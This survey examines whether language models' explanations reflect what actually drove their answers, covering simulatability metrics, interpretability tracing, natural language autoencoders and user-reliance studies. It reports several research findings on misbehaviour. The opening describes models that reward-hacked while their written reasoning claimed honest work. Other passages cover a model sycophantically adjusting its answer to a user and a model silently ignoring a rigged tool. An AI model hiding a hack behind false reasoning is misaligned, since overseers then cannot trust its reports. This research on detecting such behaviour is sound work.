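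A penalty can have this effect even if it doesn't target talk of cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training openly available models on tasks they could hack. In some runs, the researchers added a common penalty that keeps a model's output close to what it would have written before training. These models learned to hack, but their written reasoning described solving the problem properly. This is plausibly because the original model would have written about solving the problem, so that kind of reasoning drew the smallest penalty. Such a trace is worse than one that doesn't mention the hack, because it describes work the model didn't do.

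Developers can also reward models during training for stating what influenced them. Arcuschin and colleagues report that one method, verbalization fine-tuning, cut the share of undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* cautions that the test cases closely resembled the training data. A model trained this way may have learned to mention the kinds of cue that researchers plant, and might still omit other influences, such as the colour red.

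## Does the stated reason help predict the model's other answers?

A test with planted hints covers only the influences that researchers thought to plant. A more general test is whether the stated reason helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. If the reason is the real one, an observer who knows it should predict better than one who doesn't. *Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour, with or without its explanation.

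Suppose a model answers "firefighting" and explains that the red object is a fire hydrant. To test this, an experimenter shows it two other pictures:

| New picture | Answer if the model recognised a hydrant | Answer if the model guessed from the colour red |
|---|---|---|
| A yellow hydrant | Firefighting | Something else |
| A red post box | Posting letters | Firefighting |

An observer who trusts the explanation will expect the answers in the middle column. If the model instead answers that the post box is for firefighting, the explanation has misled the observer. The test also works on models that planted hints don't affect, because any model's answer should change when something relevant changes.

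### Explanations that give the answer away

In early versions of the test, observers predicted the same answer that the explanation was about. An explanation could therefore help them just by revealing the answer, which Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call label leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. For example, "People use it for fighting fires" lets anyone predict the answer "firefighting" but gives no reason for it. Good explanations, such as the hydrant fact, also reveal the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people did so about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

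Their correction uses a language model as the observer. It predicts each answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. The score, LAS, is calculated as follows:

1. Count an explanation as leaking if the observer gets the answer right from the explanation alone.
2. For the leaking explanations, subtract the observer's accuracy with the question alone from its accuracy with both. Do the same for the others.
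3. Average the two results, giving each group equal weight.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 explanations leak the model's answer. For those, the observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 95%, a gain of 25 points. For the other 20, it falls from 60% to 50%, a loss of 10 points. The average gain over all 100 is 18 points, but leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) weights the two groups equally, so it is (25 − 10) / 2 = 7.5 points.

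Correcting for leakage can reverse the verdict on a model's explanations. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the observer correctly predicted 93.7% of one model's answers with the help of its explanations. But the model's LAS was −15.8, because the explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the observer. Explanations written by people had an LAS of 4.3.

However, equal weighting is only a partial correction. It stops the leaking group, which is usually the larger one, from dominating the score, but an explanation that merely states the answer still earns credit in that group whenever the question alone wasn't enough to predict the model's answer.

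### Predicting answers to other questions

Asking about a different input removes most of the leakage. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer.

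Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation. People then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied to each question. *Precision*, the share of these implied answers that matched the model's real ones, was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that required several facts. As a check, the researchers made the models explain answers they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

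Explanations that people found more plausible were no better for predicting the model's other answers. The correlation between precision and plausibility ratings was about 0.02, while different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38. Each explanation had at most ten follow-up questions, so noise could have hidden a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar split. Like Madsen and colleagues, it tested edits that models made to change their own decision. One way of prompting the models produced edits that were smaller and closer to what people considered important, but less likely to change the decision.

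### Normalised simulatability gain

Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, so the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped. Mayne and colleagues added this comparison in February 2026. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets. Six consist of records about people, such as heart patients or employees who may leave their jobs, and the seventh of dilemmas for self-driving cars. The test works as follows:

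1. The model reads a record, chooses one of two answers (for example, whether the patient has heart disease) and explains its choice.
2. The researchers pick a second record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.
3. Five language models, called predictors, see both records and the first answer, and predict the model's answer to the second record.
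4. The predictors do this again with the explanation.
5. The model answers the second record, and the researchers score the predictions.

Using existing records avoids impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' concept-changing method to cancer records, it produced a record of a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

The researchers used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in all. Their measure is *normalised simulatability gain*, or NSG:

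NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%. NSG is therefore (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.347, so the explanations removed about 35% of the predictors' errors. An NSG of 1 would mean perfect prediction, 0 would mean no benefit, and a negative value would mean that the explanations lowered accuracy.

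All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger Qwen models scored higher, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Perfect prediction was impossible because models sometimes change their answers from run to run. A predictor that always gave Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the measured 35.6%.

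NSG differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. It was 42.8% on diabetes records and 6.0% on the self-driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) reports similarly weak results for three newer models on questions about social bias, with NSGs of 0.6% to 10.2%. On a dataset with planted hints, these three models' explanations misled the predictor.

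### A model's own explanations and borrowed ones

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor by showing which details in a heart patient's record matter. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG, in percent, for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Own explanations | Borrowed explanations |
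|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

In every model family, a model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its other answers than one borrowed from another model, even a stronger one. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 emphasised that she had only just joined, and Sonnet that her pay and position were low for someone of her age and education. A second version of her record gave her a higher degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer when they had that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other's.

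But the advantage is small. Borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of it came from information that wasn't specific to the model.

Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Such knowledge might come from observing their own reasoning or from learning about their own behaviour in training. The comparison can't establish either, because each borrowed explanation came from another model explaining its own answer, without any information about the model the explanation was then applied to. An outsider who had studied that model might explain its answers just as well.

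In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. They also trained each model, as an outsider, on the same data about the other. The outsider predicted a model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. These models made predictions and didn't write explanations, so the result doesn't refute Mayne and colleagues, but it makes it less certain that models have privileged knowledge of their own behaviour.

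### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors made the wrong prediction after seeing it. The rate of highly misleading explanations was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these predictions would have been wrong without the explanation too, so the rates overstate how often explanations caused the errors.

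In one dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people who were not in the car's path. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Its first explanation didn't mention gender, and the rule it gave should have led to the same choice both times. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same switch after giving a similar explanation. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain either switch.

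Hidden social bias doesn't seem to cause most of the failures. In the income records, misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed. In the cancer records, they were 1.83 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiotherapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use features relevant to the task.

### How the test questions and the predictor affect the result

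A reason can predict a model's answers even if the model didn't use that reason. For example, if every hydrant in the test pictures is red and nothing else is, "it is a hydrant" predicts the answers of a model that reacts only to colour.

Test questions can also be too different from the original. NSG fell steadily as Mayne and colleagues let the records differ in more features, from one to five. A very different question may test the model's other beliefs rather than how it reasoned. For example, a model might mistake a yellow hydrant for a bollard and answer "blocking cars", even though its explanation of the red hydrant was accurate.

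How much explanations help also depends on the predictor. Calculations from Mayne and colleagues' figures show that explanations removed 33% to 36% of the three weaker predictors' errors, but only about 23% of the two stronger predictors' errors. The predictors also shared a bias toward expecting answers to change. When a model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation, and in 12% to 20% with one. Part of the gain may therefore come from explanations making the first answer seem more settled, which a false reason could also do.

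A predictor may also ignore the explanation and do the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how smaller models would classify texts, for example which profession they would assign to the subject of a biography. On several datasets, the predictors were right more than 70% of the time with only the text and the category names, and explanations added little. The researchers then replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1" so that the predictors would need the explanations. The "explanation" that scored best just named the category behind each label, which is label leakage again.

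An explanation can also improve predictions by helping the predictor answer the question itself. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict models' answers to a second question about the same passage. Reasoning that Llama 3 8B wrote before its first answer raised the share of exact matches by 24.0 points, compared with 3.2 points for explanations it wrote afterwards. But Llama's reasoning also raised accuracy by an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5-mini used it to predict *other* models' answers. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

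### Training models to give predictive explanations

Developers can also train models to write explanations that help an observer predict their answers. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this mainly with planted cues, such as the user's own opinion:

1. The model answers a question with the cue and again without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer from the version with the cue, and predicts the answer without it.
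3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. If it is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction right.
5. Training makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model's reasoning noted her opinion, but justified agreeing with her only on the grounds that the matter was minor. After training, the model still gave in to her, but its reasoning showed why. It wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "yes", but "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

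On one dataset, the share of cue-changed answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% before training to 87% afterwards, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. Part of this success resembles label leakage, because the trained model's reasoning can state outright what it would have answered without the cue. That statement is useful to someone monitoring the model if it is true.

The improvement was much smaller for ordinary related questions, at about 2 points of prediction accuracy. On two of the four datasets, it came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning. Training also did little for cues against an answer, such as a fake comment marking an option as incorrect. A score combining detections and false alarms rose only from 53% to 57% for these cues, but from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an answer.

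*Self-CTRL* (2026) also proposes rewarding explanations that help an observer predict a model's behaviour. It points out that such explanations are useful even when the behaviour is bad. For example, refusing every prompt that contains the word "bomb", and no others, is a poor rule, but a user who knows it can predict when the model will refuse.

Karvonen and colleagues tried training on a wider range of behaviour. Their system finds odd responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the two inputs *a* and *b*, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had been causing it.

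When models were trained to explain such behaviour in their own words, the explanations helped weak predictors on new cases but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. It worked better to train models only to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. That improvement carried over to prompts from a different source and to planted hints.

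## Can a model's internal workings show which fact it used?

Two models can give the same answer to every test question but compute those answers differently. To find out how a model reached an answer, researchers have to examine its internal calculations, which requires access to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. So far they have done this mostly for short, simple answers.

### What researchers can read and change

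A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called *activations*. Each layer has two main parts. Attention, which is divided into many "heads", moves information between token positions, and a component called an MLP processes the information at each position.

A single number in these lists rarely has one meaning. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the activations as *features*, patterns that often match something a person can name, such as "Texas". They can record when a feature is active, and they can change it while the model runs by suppressing it, strengthening it, or copying in values from a different run.

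Reading a model's internal features shows only that the information was there, not whether the model used it. A model's "hydrant" feature might be active even though the model got "firefighting" from the colour red. But if an experimenter replaces the hydrant feature with a post box feature, leaves the colour unchanged, and the answer becomes "posting letters", then the answer depended on recognising the object. The same problem arose with attention heat maps. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) cites several studies from 2019 that cast doubt on these maps as a guide to which words mattered to a decision.

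Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It represents each number as positions on several circles, one for the remainder after dividing by 2, another for the remainder after dividing by 5, and so on. Goodfire treats recordings of these circles as correlational evidence, but moving the positions also changed the month the model gave, which is causal evidence.

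But Goodfire had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to get that effect. A model in such an unnatural state may not behave normally, and the same is true when an experimenter deletes words and leaves a broken sentence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an intervention as valid only if the model's training covered that kind of altered state.

### Tracing an unwritten fact

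Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced answers by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a replacement model that imitates the original, with 30 million features in place of its MLP neurons.
2. Run a prompt and draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each feature contributed to other features and to the answer.
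3. Remove the minor features and group the rest by meaning.
4. Return to the original model, suppress or swap a group, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model. The researchers also finalized their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

The model completed one prompt, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". For its original answer, the model had used the fact that Dallas is in Texas, though that fact appeared nowhere in its input or output. The graph also had a direct link from "Dallas"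 to "Austin", so the model combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same model correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the standard method taught in school.

The graph shows two parallel pathways instead. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives about 92. The other finds the last digit using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The two results combine to give 95.

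To identify the features, Lindsey and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. They found the same features behind the "95" in the conversation where the model explained itself.

The same team's interventions supported the split into two pathways. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92, so the account isn't exact. The model also uses the last-digit features outside plain sums. In one academic reference, it worked out a journal's publication year, 1995, from the volume number, 36. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features, the model's answer changed to 1998.

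The schoolbook explanation is correct arithmetic and supports the answer, but it doesn't describe how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The evidence for the parallel pathways is stronger than the evidence that the model never carries the 1. The researchers confirmed the pathways with interventions. They didn't find the model carrying the 1, but their method captures only part of the calculation and could have missed it.

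### A hint and a rigged tool

Tracing can also show which of two competing sources an answer came from. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have already got 4 as the answer. The model gave 0.8 for the cosine. According to the graph, it had worked backwards by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4" or "5" moved its response away from 0.8.

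*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a similar case with Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to use a tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An attribution graph showed an "ends in 91" feature already active while the model read the question. The final answer depended more on this earlier result than on the tool's, so citing the tool as the source of the answer would have been wrong.

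### What makes a model add a citation

The closest study of this kind for cited documents is *How Do LLMs Cite?*, in which van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that produce a citation. They asked the model each short factual question twice, once with a single relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with a single irrelevant sentence of the same form. They told it to add "[1]" after a fact from the document, and to answer from memory without a citation if the document was irrelevant.

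After writing "Kampala", the model can start a citation with an opening bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured how strongly it preferred the bracket. They then used *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run into the other, and scored each part of the model by how far the copy moved that preference:

Score = (preference after patching − preference with the irrelevant document) / (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

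In an invented example, the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one, and 1 after patching. The score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the copied activation restored half the difference.

No single part controls the citation. The process has roughly three stages:

- **Matching the name.** The first layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the result reaches the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, yet copying the activation at that word from one run to the other could restore or break the citation. The activation seems to record that the same name appeared in the document.
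- **Combining signals.** Many attention heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 each contribute a little. Disrupting one particular head removed more than 60% of the effect, but restoring a single head usually recovered only 10–30%. Several conditions apparently have to hold at once.
- **Starting the citation.** Later layers gather these signals at the end of the answer and favour the bracket over the full stop.

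Van Dort and Heuss reasoned that if citing depended on having used the document, the model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", should be one of the strongest influences on the citation. They found that it wasn't, and concluded that the model may cite by matching names, in a process that runs alongside the one producing the answer. This fits the planting experiments, in which citations followed matching words.

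They could also change the citations with little effect on the answers. Strengthening the relevant parts by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening another set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. But the parts that restored citations can also affect the answers. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, strengthening them raised the share of right answers from 55% to 64%, while fully correct citations rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

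The study shows that a citation is weak evidence that the passage shaped the answer, but it doesn't show that the passage had no influence. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced "Kampala", so they can't tell how far that process overlaps with the one that produced the citation. The irrelevant documents lacked both the name "Uganda" and the fact about its capital. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would test whether the name is enough to make the model cite it. The results come from one fairly small model, and nobody has yet turned them into a test for individual citations.

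### Guiding explanations with internal evidence

Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, used internal evidence to change what a model writes about its answer. They kept questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer, asked for its reasons, and had an LLM judge decide whether the explanation credited the hint. To improve the explanations, they did the following:

1. Work backwards through the layers from the start of the answer, dividing the credit for it among the words of the question. This technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, gives each word a relevance from 0 to 1.
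2. While the model writes its explanation, increase its attention to the relevant words in layers 17 to 19, where its preference for an answer takes shape.

The new attention to a word is A + αR, where A is the original attention, R is the word's relevance and α is the strength of the intervention. For Llama 3.1 8B, α was 0.06, so attention to a word with relevance 0.5 would rise from 0.02 to 0.05. Much higher values of α made the text repetitive.

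The table shows the percentage of explanations that credited the hint, based on 1,000 changed answers per hint and model.

| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained by unauthorised access | 8.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 29.6 |
| Answer in metadata | 3.0 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 22.3 |
| Someone's opinion | 36.1 | 47.7 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| Answer in grading code | 2.8 | 10.7 | 14.4 | 17.3 |

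Most explanations still left out the hint, except when the hint was an opinion given to Qwen. Changing the prompt sometimes helped more than the intervention. When the researchers told Llama to list any outside hints separately, it credited the unauthorised-access hint in 48.3% of explanations without the intervention and 62.3% with it. Adjusting α for each answer raised the rate for the grading-code hint from 10.7% to 34.0%.

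Credit also depended on who gave the hint. Before the intervention, Llama credited a Stanford professor in 21.2% of explanations and a taxi driver in 2.3%, although the hint had changed its answer in every case counted. The intervention raised these figures to 43.8% and 13.0%.

These scores can't distinguish a more accurate explanation from one that mentions hints more often. The hint had changed the answer in every case, so crediting it was always right. A fairer test would add questions where the hint made no difference and count how often the model credited it anyway.

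### What tracing leaves out

Alon and colleagues could test the explanations that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave, but couldn't apply their own method to these models because outsiders have no access to their internals. Even with access to Claude's internals, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and estimate that even these capture a small fraction of what the model does.

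Their graphs also don't explain attention. In the cosine example, the graph shows how the model used the hint but not why it attended to it. Fully tracing a long chain of reasoning also takes a great deal of computation, according to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026).

Even when an intervention succeeds, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends checking how much of the behaviour an internal explanation accounts for, and whether the explanation holds when someone rewords the prompt or repeats the analysis with different random settings.

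### Descriptions need a test they can fail

Natural language autoencoders are an alternative to tracing that requires fewer resources. One language model describes an activation in plain English, and a second reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced the method to the public as "turning Claude's thoughts into text".

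In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without correctly explaining it. They imagine a description that links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The link to apologetic words may be all the second model needs to rebuild the activation. If someone replaced the rest with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the rebuild might be just as good.

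In the hydrant example, a description might be "a fire hydrant, which the model is using to choose 'firefighting'". The words "fire hydrant" could be enough to rebuild the activation even if the model based its answer on the colour. Šekrst and Geld therefore require an independent check that could prove the description wrong. The Dallas experiment meets this standard because the model could have kept answering "Austin" after the researchers replaced Texas with California.

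An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B supports their argument. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compared an autoencoder that started from ordinary descriptions with one that started from deliberately false ones. They rebuilt activations almost equally well, scoring 0.70 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. Yet 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims about the text were implausible. The first did better, but only 7.6% of its claims were plausible, down from 21% before training that rewarded accurate rebuilding.

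Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate, especially about the general theme of a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting true claims harmed the rebuild more than deleting false ones, so the score is weakly connected with truth. But they tested only claims about the text, not about what the model was doing with it. They recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and checking these by other means, as they did with the rigged tool.

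In another check, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activation and applied the corresponding change inside the model, which then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affected the choice, but not that it was a belief about rewards. The edit could have had the same effect if the activation was a representation of the instructions or a simple tendency towards even numbers.

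They propose reporting what a description identifies separately from the effect it attributes to the activation, and treating that effect as a hypothesis until an intervention supports it. But such a check may be unavailable where people most want one. If an activation is described as the model suspecting it is being tested, researchers can check whether the activation changes between tests and ordinary use, but it might be responding only to the artificial style of the test prompts.

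## Do supporting facts help people catch wrong answers?

Most people who use an AI system can't examine its internals or rerun it without the evidence, so they have to decide whether to accept an answer based on the answer itself and whatever support the system offers. Researchers study this decision by giving people right and wrong answers with different kinds of support and recording which answers they accept.

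### Trust and appropriate reliance

Many studies ask people how much they trust an answer, but more trust is an improvement only if the answer is right. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 50 wrong. If adding a supporting fact to each answer persuades people to accept all 100, they trust the answers more but catch none of the errors.

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Measuring it requires both the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers that they accept. Good supporting facts widen the gap between the two.

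People may also report less trust in an AI system without changing how they act on its answers. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an AI system's answer into separate claims and marks the ones that the source papers don't support. They had 26 researchers edit AI-written text with this interface and with one that gave ordinary citations. The researchers trusted the AI system significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they didn't change its text significantly more. The study measured edits by the number of characters changed, so it can't show whether the researchers corrected the errors.

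### Hard problems with half the answers wrong

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested different kinds of support for AI answers to problems that most participants couldn't solve. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they knew enough to engage with an explanation. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

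The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which received:

- the answer alone
- the answer and R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace, written by another model
- the answer and a one-sided explanation by DeepSeek V3, which had instructions to explain why the answer was correct even when it was wrong
- the answer and arguments for and against it, also by DeepSeek V3

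In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy is the share of all judgements that were correct. All figures are percentages.

| Support | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Wrong answers accepted (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.3 | 60.9 | 53.8 | 53 | 54.2 |
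| Reasoning trace | 57.9 | 76.0 | 60.4 | 55 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 55.4 | 64.6 | 56.2 | 52 | 51.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 56.2 | 75.0 | 58.3 | 58 | 58.0 |
| For and against | 59.1 | 67.7 | 60.4 | 47 | 46.9 |

Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from precision and recall:

Wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

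For reasoning traces, the share is 0.760 × 0.421 / 0.579 = 0.55. Palod and colleagues also report the shares directly. Their figures differ from the calculated ones by about a percentage point, which is enough to reverse the order of the answer alone and the reasoning trace.

### Did the explanations create false trust?

In a study by Palod and colleagues, 47.3% of the answers people accepted were wrong when they saw the answer alone, compared with 41.9% when they also saw a reasoning trace and 43.9% when they also saw a one-sided explanation. Palod and colleagues call this share false trust, yet they conclude that traces and one-sided explanations increased it compared with giving no explanation. They attribute the high figure for the answer alone to the participants' limited knowledge of the subject. But they assigned people to the groups at random, so the other groups should have had the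 same limitation.

The share of wrong answers accepted doesn't support the claim about traces either. People shown a trace accepted about as many wrong answers as people shown only the answer, and many more right ones. The claim fits one-sided explanations somewhat better. These raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but they raised acceptance of right answers by about 14.

The groups are too small to show whether supporting facts help people catch wrong answers. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even if every judgement were independent, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 14 points. The true margin is probably wider because each person contributed four of those judgements. The 4-point rise with one-sided explanations and the 7-point fall with arguments for and against could easily be due to chance. The clearest effect is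 that traces and one-sided explanations made people accept more right answers, but it is only just outside the margin.

### Arguments for and against

Giving people arguments for and against an answer is still the most promising format in this experiment. People who had both accepted the fewest wrong answers, and they accepted more right answers than people who had the answer alone. Palod and colleagues describe it as the only format that improved on the answer alone in both respects, but by their own figures the summary did too, though by less.

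Arguments against an answer might help by pointing to a real error, or they might just make people more doubtful. For one correct answer to a calculus problem, the arguments against it listed possible slips, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without identifying an actual mistake. If such arguments only made people more doubtful, acceptance of right and wrong answers should fall by similar amounts. Compared with one-sided explanations, giving both sides lowered acceptance of right answers by about 7 points and of wrong answers by about 11. This difference is weak evidence that the arguments contained useful information, and a larger study would have to confirm it.

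Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend a similar format. Doctors using it would be much more likely to recognise an empty objection than Palod and colleagues' participants were, because they could check the objection against the patient's record.

### The explanations people found most helpful

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI system had reached its answer. People said yes for 56.5% of the reasoning traces, 64.0% of the summaries, 72.4% of the arguments for and against, and 83.0% of the one-sided explanations. A different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, from only the problem and the answer. The ratings measure plausibility, and here the most plausible explanations had the weakest connection to how R1 reached its answers.

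A trace that people find unhelpful can still warn them that the answer may be wrong. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so distrusting them was usually right. A developer who rewrote every confusing trace to read smoothly could remove this signal.

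### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The participants in that experiment had nothing to check the explanations against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) also gave people links to sources. The 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Each of its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, mostly accurate pages, and participants weren't allowed to search the web themselves.

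| Support | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average for right and wrong answers. People with no support accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot study.

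Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in wrong answers accepted.

Which format is best depends on how often the system is right. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, they would get more answers correct with both than with sources alone once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, people would answer 74% of questions correctly with both and 69% with sources alone. They would still accept more of the wrong answers when given both, so sources alone might be better where a single error would be very serious.

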